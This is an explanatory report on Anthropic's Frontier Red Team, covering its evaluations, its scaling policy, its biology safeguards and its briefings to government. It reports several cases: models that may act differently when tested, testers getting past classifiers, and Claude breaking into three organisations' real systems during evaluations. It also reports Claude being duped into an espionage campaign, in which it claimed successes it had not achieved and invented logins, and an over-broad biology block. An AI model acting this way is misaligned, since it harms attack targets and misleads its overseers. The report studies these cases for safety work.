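# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team: its strategy of early warning and informing governments

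## What the team says it is for

The Frontier Red Team is a research group at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. It studies what frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) could do if misused or acting on their own, and reports the results to the company, governments and the public. Most of its published work concerns hacking, biological weapons and models that act for long stretches without supervision. The team's leaders say that finding such abilities early gives everyone concerned time to prepare.

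Logan Graham, who leads the team, helped found it in 2022, according to Goldman (2025) in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*. Graham had spent the previous two years as a special adviser to the British prime minister, and the CV he filed with the US House of Representatives (Graham, 2025) says he started the job in November 2022. There may not have been much of a team at first. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, Anthropic's response to the British government from the second half of 2023 or later, describes a former UK official, evidently Graham, as still "launching a new research team". Schechner counted 11 people in the Wall Street Journal in December 2024. Goldman put the number at about 15 in September 2025, and Graham's CV from December 2025 lists 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors. The next public figure, about 30 people, covers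 more than the team, because it counts everyone in the three research groups that Anthropic merged in March 2026, according to Field in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, a job advertisement still online in May 2026, describes the team as "small, focused".

The name comes from computer security, where a red team tries to break into its own organisation's systems so that the organisation can fix weaknesses before an outsider finds them. Graham told Goldman that Anthropic's team instead protects society from the company's own products. Its members study what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, and they forecast what new abilities models will have next year. They also have instructions to publicise their findings. Graham knew of no other team with that task, although OpenAI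 and Google DeepMind also test their models for dangerous abilities.

The team's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), an early public account of the work, describes how to build one. The researchers first work with specialists who have decades of experience to define a threat model: which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurately and how often the model would have to answer. The specialists then spend a hundred hours or more with the model, learning how to question it and get round its refusals. The researchers use what comes out of those sessions to make automated tests, which they can rerun on every later model.

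In cybersecurity, many of these tests are Capture the Flag exercises, in which contestants break into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a hidden code. Anthropic reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that in less than a year Claude went from solving under a quarter of one set, written for high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of it. The researchers also wrote their own challenges to rule out the possibility that Claude had seen the answers in training.

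A score of this kind doesn't show how much a model would help an actual person. To find out, the team measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. One group gets the model, another gets only the internet, and the researchers compare the results. Many of the abilities tested are also dual-use, meaning that they can be used to help or to harm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes one example, in which the team had Claude search the Firefox browser's code for flaws, as a defender would, and then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them.

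### How the stated purpose changed

In July 2023 Anthropic presented the work mainly as information for specialists to share among themselves. A trial project in biology had convinced the company that models might soon pose risks to national security. It said it was sharing its findings with government and other labs, and piloting a process for developers to disclose dangers and remedies to others who needed to know. It also called for new, impartial third parties to run national-security evaluations. It did not publish the details of its findings, which it considered too sensitive.

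By early 2025 the team was describing a wider audience. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, a recruiting post, team member Heaton (2025) wrote that the mission was to find out whether models have critical, advanced capabilities and to help "the world to prepare". A month later Anthropic added an argument that would appeal more to investors and to officials worried about competition, writing that the work "helps us move faster, not slower". The reasoning is that a company that has written its tests in advance and committed to thresholds that call for more security can develop new models quickly and still be confident that it is acting responsibly.

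The team opened its own blog, Red, in August 2025, where Anthropic said it hoped to be useful to policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers. Four months later, Graham told two House subcommittees that the team's job was to build "an early warning system for advanced risks from AI", so that Anthropic could reduce those risks and the world could prepare as far ahead as possible (printed record in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). On its page about the team in November 2026, Anthropic described the aim as speeding up coordination on AI safety "by producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them".

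Defence is the biggest addition to the team's stated aims. Anthropic wrote about mitigations from the start, but in 2023 it meant changes to its own models, such as different training and filters that catch harmful answers. In 2026, the defences are largely for other people's systems. Anthropic's 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* includes "building the defenses that matter" in the team's goal. The team page features a vulnerability scanner that open-source projects can opt into, and a project in which researchers used Claude to prove security properties in more than 100 open-source libraries. By August, going by Anthropic's *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, the team was also running Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their software, and was setting up a new group to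 research, build and deploy cyber defences.

The team's list of subjects has also changed. The 2025 blog and Graham's testimony listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, but the current page replaces biosecurity with national security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, still includes a threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

### The reasoning as a chain

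Together, these statements amount to a theory of change, an account of how a group expects its work to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. The chain below is a reconstruction from parts that Graham, Clark (the co-founder who oversees the team) and Anthropic stated at different times and to different audiences.

1. The team measures an ability before it is strong enough to be dangerous.
2. Anthropic uses the result to set its own safeguards and to decide how to release the model.
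3. The team publishes what it has found.
4. The team briefs governments, and Anthropic lets their experts test the models.
5. Anthropic supports its policy proposals with the evidence.
6. Officials, other developers and defenders act in time.

Measuring an ability early is useful only if the tests show what a model can really do. In 2025 the team and outside experts at Carnegie Mellon University tested models on simulated networks of about 50 machines. The models could not carry out an attack on their own, but with software tools that the researchers had built, Claude and other models reproduced a known large-scale theft of personal data from a credit agency. The same model could therefore look harmless or dangerous depending on what the testers gave it. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations the possibility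 that this happens more often, and that models have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Goldman quotes, doubts that anyone has a safe and effective method of testing these systems. Clark defends the tests on the grounds that they are unpublished, so no model can have learned the answers. That addresses scores that are too high, but not abilities that the testers failed to draw out, which is the worse mistake for an early-warning system. Testing can also do damage. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

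To guide Anthropic's own decisions, the tests must above all give enough warning. Safeguards take months to build, so the company has to start on them while the tests still show a model to be below the threshold. It also has to be willing to lose money by acting on the results. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that Anthropic's seriousness depends on whether it would put its business second when its policy team raised a legitimate national-security concern, and that nobody could yet know whether it would.

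Publishing a precise account of how a model helps with a weapon would also help someone trying to build one. The team has handled this risk case by case. It held back the biology details in 2023, and for nuclear weapons it left the testing of Claude to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which worked in a classified environment. As a result, outsiders cannot check what the team withholds, and they have reason to want to, because the warnings come from a company that sells the models.

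Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of frightening lawmakers into rules that would favour Anthropic. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". Huang has commercial interests too, but that doesn't invalidate the suspicion, and Clark has been open about the work's commercial benefits. He told Goldman that the team's main purpose was safety insight, and that Anthropic also expected the work to lead to a far larger market for AI. He described safety research to Field as "not a cost center but a profit center". These commercial interests don't make the team's findings false, but a sceptical official needs a way to confirm them without relying on Anthropic. This is the best argument for letting governments test the models themselves. By early 2025, the US and British AI institutes had begun testing them before release.

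Briefings and policy proposals depend on officials who are able to act. At the hearing where Graham testified, Representative James Walkinshaw submitted a statement listing technical staff whom the Trump administration had dismissed or driven out, including engineers and data scientists at the US Digital Service and recently recruited AI experts. Walkinshaw was attacking the administration, but the problem is real, because a technical warning is of little use to an agency with nobody left to interpret it. Graham, who leads the team, has continued to make the policy case in public. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reports that he called for such standards in July 2026, arguing that models can hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves.

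Whether others act in time depends on how much warning they get, which is the part the team controls least. In 2023 Anthropic thought that serious biological risks might be two to three years off. By Anthropic's account, Claude's hacking ability went from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate within a year, less time than most legislatures take to pass a law. The turn towards building defences makes sense in this light, because a team that releases a vulnerability scanner no longer relies entirely on others to respond.

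### Three kinds of warning

Of the warnings the team can give, a forecast leaves the most time to respond because it comes before the ability exists, but it is also the easiest to ignore. Heaton lists predicting when abilities will emerge as one of the team's tasks. Clark told Goldman in September 2025 that Anthropic's expectation of "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027" came directly from the kinds of tests the team was running.

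A finding about a new model before its release is firmer, because the model exists and others can test it. Anthropic can respond by adding safeguards, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, or by withholding the model, as it did with Mythos Preview in 2026. Everyone else has time to respond until another developer releases an equally capable model, and Anthropic does not control when that happens.

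Reports of misuse have the strongest evidence, but they come after somebody has already tried to do harm. For Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the team took 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over twelve months and sorted them by the attack techniques their owners used. A separate Threat Intelligence team, which wrote Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also studies misuse and shares what it learns with authorities and other companies when it thinks that appropriate. Such reports can still give early warning to people who haven't been attacked yet. Graham used one this way in the 2025 testimony, presenting a Chinese espionage campaign run through Claude as a first sign of what was coming.

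### A research team in the policy department

Until March 2026 the team belonged to Anthropic's policy organisation, which Clark led. This was unusual because Anthropic's other safety and security teams answered to its technical leadership, and the comparable groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sit closer to research and technical security. Clark told Goldman that it was a "very intentional decision", since the team exists to produce evidence for public debate as well as for the company's own choices. The chain supports this explanation, as four of its six links involve people outside Anthropic, and dealing with those people is a policy department's job. Still, Heaton described the team as embedded in both the policy and research organisations, which it would have to be to get access to unreleased models.

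In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into the new Anthropic Institute, an in-house think tank, along with the groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy. Clark moved with it, as Head of Public Benefit. Public Policy, which argues for the company's positions on issues such as export controls and energy, became a separate organisation under Sarah Heck. Formally, the people who produce the evidence no longer share a department with the people who lobby, although the job advertisement from May still listed the team under the policy organisation.

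Field asked what would happen if the institute's research made Anthropic look bad. Clark replied that the co-founders had similar values about public disclosure, and that Amodei had agreed the week before that transparency was important even when it caused trouble for the company's image. Clark's assurance concerns the intentions of a few people. Anthropic promised candid reporting when it announced the institute, but the announcement included no rule requiring the company to publish unwelcome results.

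## Biology tests and Anthropic's own release decisions

Anthropic has used the Frontier Red Team's results in its own decisions most often in biology. It does so under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy adopted in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, which it calls a capability threshold, and the team tests new models against it. Under the original policy, if a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and model theft.

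A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic applied its ordinary safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), to models below the threshold and reserved AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that reached it.

The hard part is deciding when a model has reached the threshold. At first Anthropic specified its tests in advance and aimed for a safety margin, so that a model would trigger them while it was still about a sixfold scale-up short of danger. It dropped both practices in October 2024. In a review from that month, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company admitted that its methods could not confidently predict the margin and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing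 out a model's full abilities. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold, or else apply the stricter safeguards. The new rule was more cautious about the model being tested, but only informal estimates replaced the margin, which was the part of the policy meant to provide extra time.

### From expert probing to controlled trials

The biology work began before the policy. Over six months in 2023, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning a Claude model through a secure interface, without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to the public version. The model rarely gave detailed, accurate answers at an expert's level in most areas, but it did so more often in some, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought the model's advantage over using the internet alone was probably still small, but expected it to grow quickly and warned that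 the risk could become real in two to three years.

By the time Anthropic announced the project's results in July, it had added the resulting training changes and filters to its public model. The experts couldn't establish how much the model helped compared with a search engine, because the project had no comparison group. Anthropic listed an experiment to measure this among the most important to run next.

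By February 2025 it had a worrying result of this kind from a controlled trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic held the model back for ten days, according to TIME's cover story of March 2026. Booth's *Behind my first TIME cover* describes nearly a dozen interviews with Anthropic executives and researchers for that story, so much of the account comes from inside the company. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reported the same episode earlier. It opens with a Slack message that reached Amodei in mid-February, days before the release, when Anthropic was rushing to keep up with its competitors. Senior safety staff were concerned that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create bioweapons.

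Anthropic published some of its evidence in March 2025. In small studies, its employees and outside participants from the firm Sepal AI wrote plans for a bioweapon scenario, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but even their best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. Some of the experts who questioned the model saw it improving on parts of the problem, while others found too many critical failures for an attack to succeed.

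Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't reliably guide a novice, and released it under ASL-2. The studies were too small to support a much stronger conclusion, and the groups hadn't all used the same version of Claude. But within a year, Claude had gone from below the level of leading virologists to comfortably above it on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Anthropic wrote that its models were getting closer to the ASL-3 threshold and that it was investing more to prepare the safeguards, which it had published plans for the previous October.

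### The precaution taken with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3 in May 2025. The main evidence for that decision was a larger study of the same kind. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes it. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic noted that a similar experiment in 2023, with earlier models, had found no statistically significant difference.

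Someone with a better plan on paper may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic had run a pilot in 2024 to test this. Eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without it, which suggests that a lack of hands-on experience may be less of an obstacle than many experts assume. The pilot was too small and its tasks too basic to settle the question, and Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger study.

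Anthropic therefore never claimed to have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the model was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule the risk out. If later tests were reassuring, the company could go back to ASL-2.

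The stricter safeguards included improved classifiers, separate AI systems that scan questions and answers for dangerous material, especially the long chains of specific questions that someone building a weapon might ask. Anthropic also offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past all of a model's safeguards at once, and had paid one researcher $25,000 for finding one. It strengthened its security against theft, though it judged that a nation state could still have stolen the model. About a week before the release, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable for biology, but changing the standard just before having to meet it will attract suspicion.

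The decision also provides a check on the July 2023 forecast, whose two-to-three-year window ran from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Anthropic applied ASL-3 after 22 months, slightly before the window opened. The forecast was a good guide to when the company would need stronger safeguards, but it is weaker evidence about the actual risk, because Anthropic made the prediction, designed the tests and decided what the results meant. Anthropic had also predicted a real risk, whereas in May 2025 it could say only that it could not rule one out.

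Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), a physician's commentary, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the findings before publication. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, she called them real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances. The timing fits the forecast fairly well, although the cases are evidence of worrying research rather than an attack.

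### What the 2026 policy changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the RSP and weakened the link between test results and release. In earlier versions, the company publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the new version drops this language and the implied promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if others don't.

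Little has changed for models that can help a novice with a known weapon, because Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The main change is at the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons and better-resourced groups. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that any developer whose model reaches this threshold make a strong argument that neither misuse nor theft of the model will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat.

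The policy's remaining promises to delay a model do not cover biology. Anthropic promises to wait for adequate safeguards if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at the frontier can show strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. Biology results now go into a written assessment of risks and benefits, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve. Even an alarming result no longer triggers a commitment to delay by itself. Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it would do so if it couldn't meet even the safeguards it has promised unconditionally.

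Anthropic gave several reasons for the change and used biology to illustrate the first. Models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. The company also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic could add its own safeguards as a precaution, but it found that such uncertain evidence made a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

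The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act when a threshold was crossed. Instead, it wrote, "safety-oriented discussions have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level", where the priorities had become competitiveness and growth. It also thought one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. RAND, a research organisation, had judged security against the most capable state attackers to be "currently not possible". And if Anthropic paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

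Another reason, from Williams and Freund, is that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have brought very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive could bias how the company interprets its own tests, including the red team's. Removing it should make candid results easier to publish, but it does so by making them easier to ignore.

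Williams and Freund still have reservations. They argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a document admitting high risk while defending a release would do the same. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. And if the underlying problem is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, anticipated some of the anger in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. Williams and Freund agree that the old promise had an escape clause, but fault Anthropic for letting people believe it was binding. Their view went from rather negative to more positive, mainly because of the two kinds of document that Anthropic introduced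 to replace the promise.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, mostly with dates. By January 2027, for instance, the company wants its internal attempts to break its safeguards to outperform those of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. The goals aren't binding, and in May 2026 Anthropic postponed one security deadline from that month to the end of September to concentrate on other security work.

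Anthropic also produces a risk report every three to six months, which covers the safeguards as well as the models and gives an overall judgment. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty.

The rating for known weapons relied partly on safeguards that had a large gap. From May 2025 until April 2026, the biology classifiers were off for all traffic through the platforms on which contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without checks that would have stopped even a low-level threat. The setting that turned off blocking also turned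 off logging, so nobody reviewed suspicious exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search transcripts from the whole period, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards.

Anthropic disclosed all this in its August 2026 risk report and lowered its verdict on the earlier period. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this "a quiet retroactive downgrade". The search found little sign of harm, but the ASL-3 decision of May 2025 was not fully in force for eleven months, and the company published a favourable rating during that time. The disclosure at least counts in favour of the risk reports, since few outsiders could have discovered the gap.

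### Biology results for the 2026 models

Anthropic now uses two labels for its biology judgments. CB-1 means a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 means it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. In its system cards, which it publishes with new models, the company treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

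Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, a more powerful model, fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Until May 2026, the threshold was whether a model could significantly help such groups obtain weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic then revised the definition. The weapon now has to be only about as bad as COVID-19, but the model has to substitute for scarce human experts, not just give significant help. Mythos 5 might have crossed the older threshold, depending on how destructive a weapon it could help to make.

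Anthropic acted as though the danger were serious. It released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests had shown the model could significantly help malicious users, and that the company knew the block would frustrate legitimate ones. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology questions it diverted by about 85 percent. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unusable for professional biology research.

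In September, Anthropic again placed a new model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1, the version for general use. The measurements clearly affect what customers get, but they have much less effect on whether and when Anthropic releases a model.

### Whether the tests measure the danger

All of these decisions depend on tests that some experts distrust. Stuart Russell makes the broadest objection, doubting that anyone can test such systems safely and effectively. Anthropic came close to conceding part of this in February 2026, when it wrote that the science of evaluation wasn't developed enough to give conclusive answers. Its reply, in effect, is that under a precautionary rule, doubt alone is enough to bring in the safeguards. This works while safeguards are manageable, as they were for ASL-3. It doesn't help if a test makes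 a dangerous model look harmless, because the company would then have no doubt to act on.

Other critics look at the individual tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calculates that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, compared with 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can inspect sample questions from these tests and compare scores between companies. Epoch found that developers publish too little about their other tests for readers to know what the results mean. Anthropic's trials with human participants are closer to the real threat than question-and-answer tests, but they are harder for outsiders to check.

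*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the most detailed recent criticism, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but finds that this judgment relies heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated design task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. They are most concerned that Anthropic reported no outside check of its biology findings before release, although it gave other organisations a near-final version of the model to test for other risks. Government testers have examined earlier models, but readers of the published material cannot use that work to verify this judgment.

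METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the February risk report, on the automation of AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. But the RSP requires Anthropic to commission a full external review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. A biology finding doesn't trigger this requirement, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for a review.

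### Whether the business comes second

A voluntary policy also depends on the company's willingness to keep it. When Anthropic released Opus 4, Perrigo pointed out that the company judged its own compliance and faced no outside penalty for breaking the policy beyond possible damage to its reputation. Goldman reported in September 2025 that two non-profits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, had studied the leading developers, including Anthropic. The non-profits described the developers' risk management as "unacceptable" and found a "striking lack of commitment to many areas of safety". They reached those verdicts before Anthropic published its risk reports and roadmap, which answer some of the complaint about transparency, and before it dropped its promise to pause. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing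 catastrophic risk, so publishing one is no longer wholly voluntary, though companies still largely choose the contents.

Anthropic originally argued that the policy made safety a commercial necessity, because the company would lose customers if a model's release had to wait for safeguards. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company "really" didn't want to affect customers and was trying to prepare in advance. The ASL-3 work is good evidence that this incentive was effective. The 2026 revision weakened it, and public goals that Anthropic can reschedule put less pressure on the company.

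Herb Lin's test, whether the company will put its business second to a legitimate security concern, is therefore still hard to apply to biology. Anthropic has delayed one model for ten days, adopted safeguards that it couldn't prove were necessary, and sold Fable 5 in a form that was of little use to professional biologists. Those were real sacrifices, but it chose the broad block on Fable 5 partly because it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months, and it has not given up a general release because of a biology result. It did withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026, because of the model's ability to hack.

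## Working with US agencies and Congress in 2025

Anthropic's testers can take a worrying result directly to the people who decide whether to release a model. Persuading governments to act is harder, because officials have to receive the evidence, believe it and find a use for it. In 2025, Anthropic had several ways of presenting this evidence to officials.

### How officials saw the evidence

Anthropic informed governments most regularly by letting them test its models. In August 2024 it signed an agreement with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI can test Claude for dangerous abilities before and after release. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, told a House committee that this had been key to the government's understanding of current models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a similar agreement, and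 both are voluntary.

Anthropic described some of the results in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It gave the testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, internal documents, and the scores that its classifiers assigned to each attempted attack. Anthropic has reason to praise the partnership, but it acknowledged that the testers got past the classifiers in several ways. One of their methods led it to redesign the system instead of fixing a single flaw. Anthropic made all the changes it describes, and it gives no example of an official acting differently because of a result.

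The government had to do much of the work of testing Claude on nuclear weapons because the relevant knowledge is secret, and a company can't easily judge whether an answer is dangerous if it isn't allowed to know the correct one. From April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. Goldman reports that the models could not reveal sensitive nuclear information.

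The agency then helped Anthropic build a classifier as a safeguard, to separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic explains that the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into the classifier. Testing it was harder, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, and the NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.

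The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 96.2 percent, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful. Real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless, which made the test a poor measure of how often the classifier would raise false alarms. In use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running.

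This is the clearest case from 2025 of evidence leading to action. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered it as a joint achievement, though much of the crucial information went from the government to the company. Anthropic knew how to build the filter but needed officials' knowledge of what was dangerous.

Anthropic mostly gave members of Congress demonstrations and testimony. Representative Nancy Mace invited Anthropic and two other companies to show their technology at a public roundtable on July 22, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chair Mace Announces Bipartisan Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The details of Anthropic's demonstration come from Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), which warrants some caution because it is a machine-written summary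 and gets Mace's name wrong.

By that account, Kevin Troy of the Frontier Red Team showed members the simulated data theft that the team had staged with Carnegie Mellon, a re-creation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. He said the attack took well under an hour and cost about ten cents with the researchers' tools. He also urged more outside testing and mentioned a Defense Department award to Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

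### From an espionage campaign to a hearing

The warning that made the most impression on Congress in 2025 came from a real attack. In mid-September, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which is separate from the Frontier Red Team, discovered that hackers were using Claude to spy on governments and companies. A human operator named a target, and Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses with widely available security tools, tried to break in, and sorted whatever it stole by intelligence value. The hackers told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing and split the work among many accounts so that each piece looked harmless.

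Graham gave the figures in written testimony, which the House Committee on Homeland Security printed. The hackers went after about 30 targets and succeeded in a handful of cases. By Anthropic's preliminary estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, the equivalent of a ten-person team under one operator. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its evidence included the choice of targets, the network the hackers used to hide, and working hours that matched Chinese lunch breaks and public holidays.

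According to the testimony, however, Claude often claimed successes it hadn't had and made up login details, so the operators had to check its work. People still approved the important steps, such as moving from surveying a system to attacking it. None of the techniques were new to security specialists.

Anthropic published its report in November. On November 26, House leaders cited it in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Graham testified on December 17, about three months after the discovery, which is quick for Congress. In its letter to Amodei, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) repeated the report's point that Claude had exaggerated its progress and invented results.

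Some of this care was missing at the hearing. Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", although Graham had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the hackers might still be hiding inside the program, and Graham had to explain that nobody had broken into Anthropic. Members barely asked about the limits. Those from both parties clearly believed the warning, but they often understood it as something simpler and more frightening than what Anthropic had reported.

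Royal Hansen of Google also testified, saying his company had found malicious software that used language models to rewrite itself during an attack. Google competes with Anthropic and reached its conclusion from different evidence, which somewhat reduces the concern that one company was exaggerating.

Magaziner asked why Anthropic had needed about two weeks to notice the attack, and thought that a request to find weaknesses ought to raise an immediate alarm. Graham replied that the hackers had gone to great lengths to hide. Magaziner's suggestion is hard to apply because defenders make the same request every day. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had relied mostly on monitoring users' behaviour from outside the model to spot malicious activity, and less on guardrails inside it.

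Two other exchanges exposed a weakness in the strategy. Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, so that he could thank its staff, and Graham couldn't name one. Representative Dale Strong asked what the department and its cybersecurity agency could see when someone misused an AI tool, and Graham wasn't familiar with that. Graham runs a research team and may not handle those contacts, but an early-warning system needs a known recipient. Representative Bennie Thompson pointed out in a submitted statement that the cybersecurity agency had lost hundreds of employees that year.

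Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, ended it by telling the witnesses "You have got our attention" and proposing a working group to report back to Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the committee's staff the following April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), and committee members watched a live demonstration of Mythos Preview in May.

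### What Graham asked for

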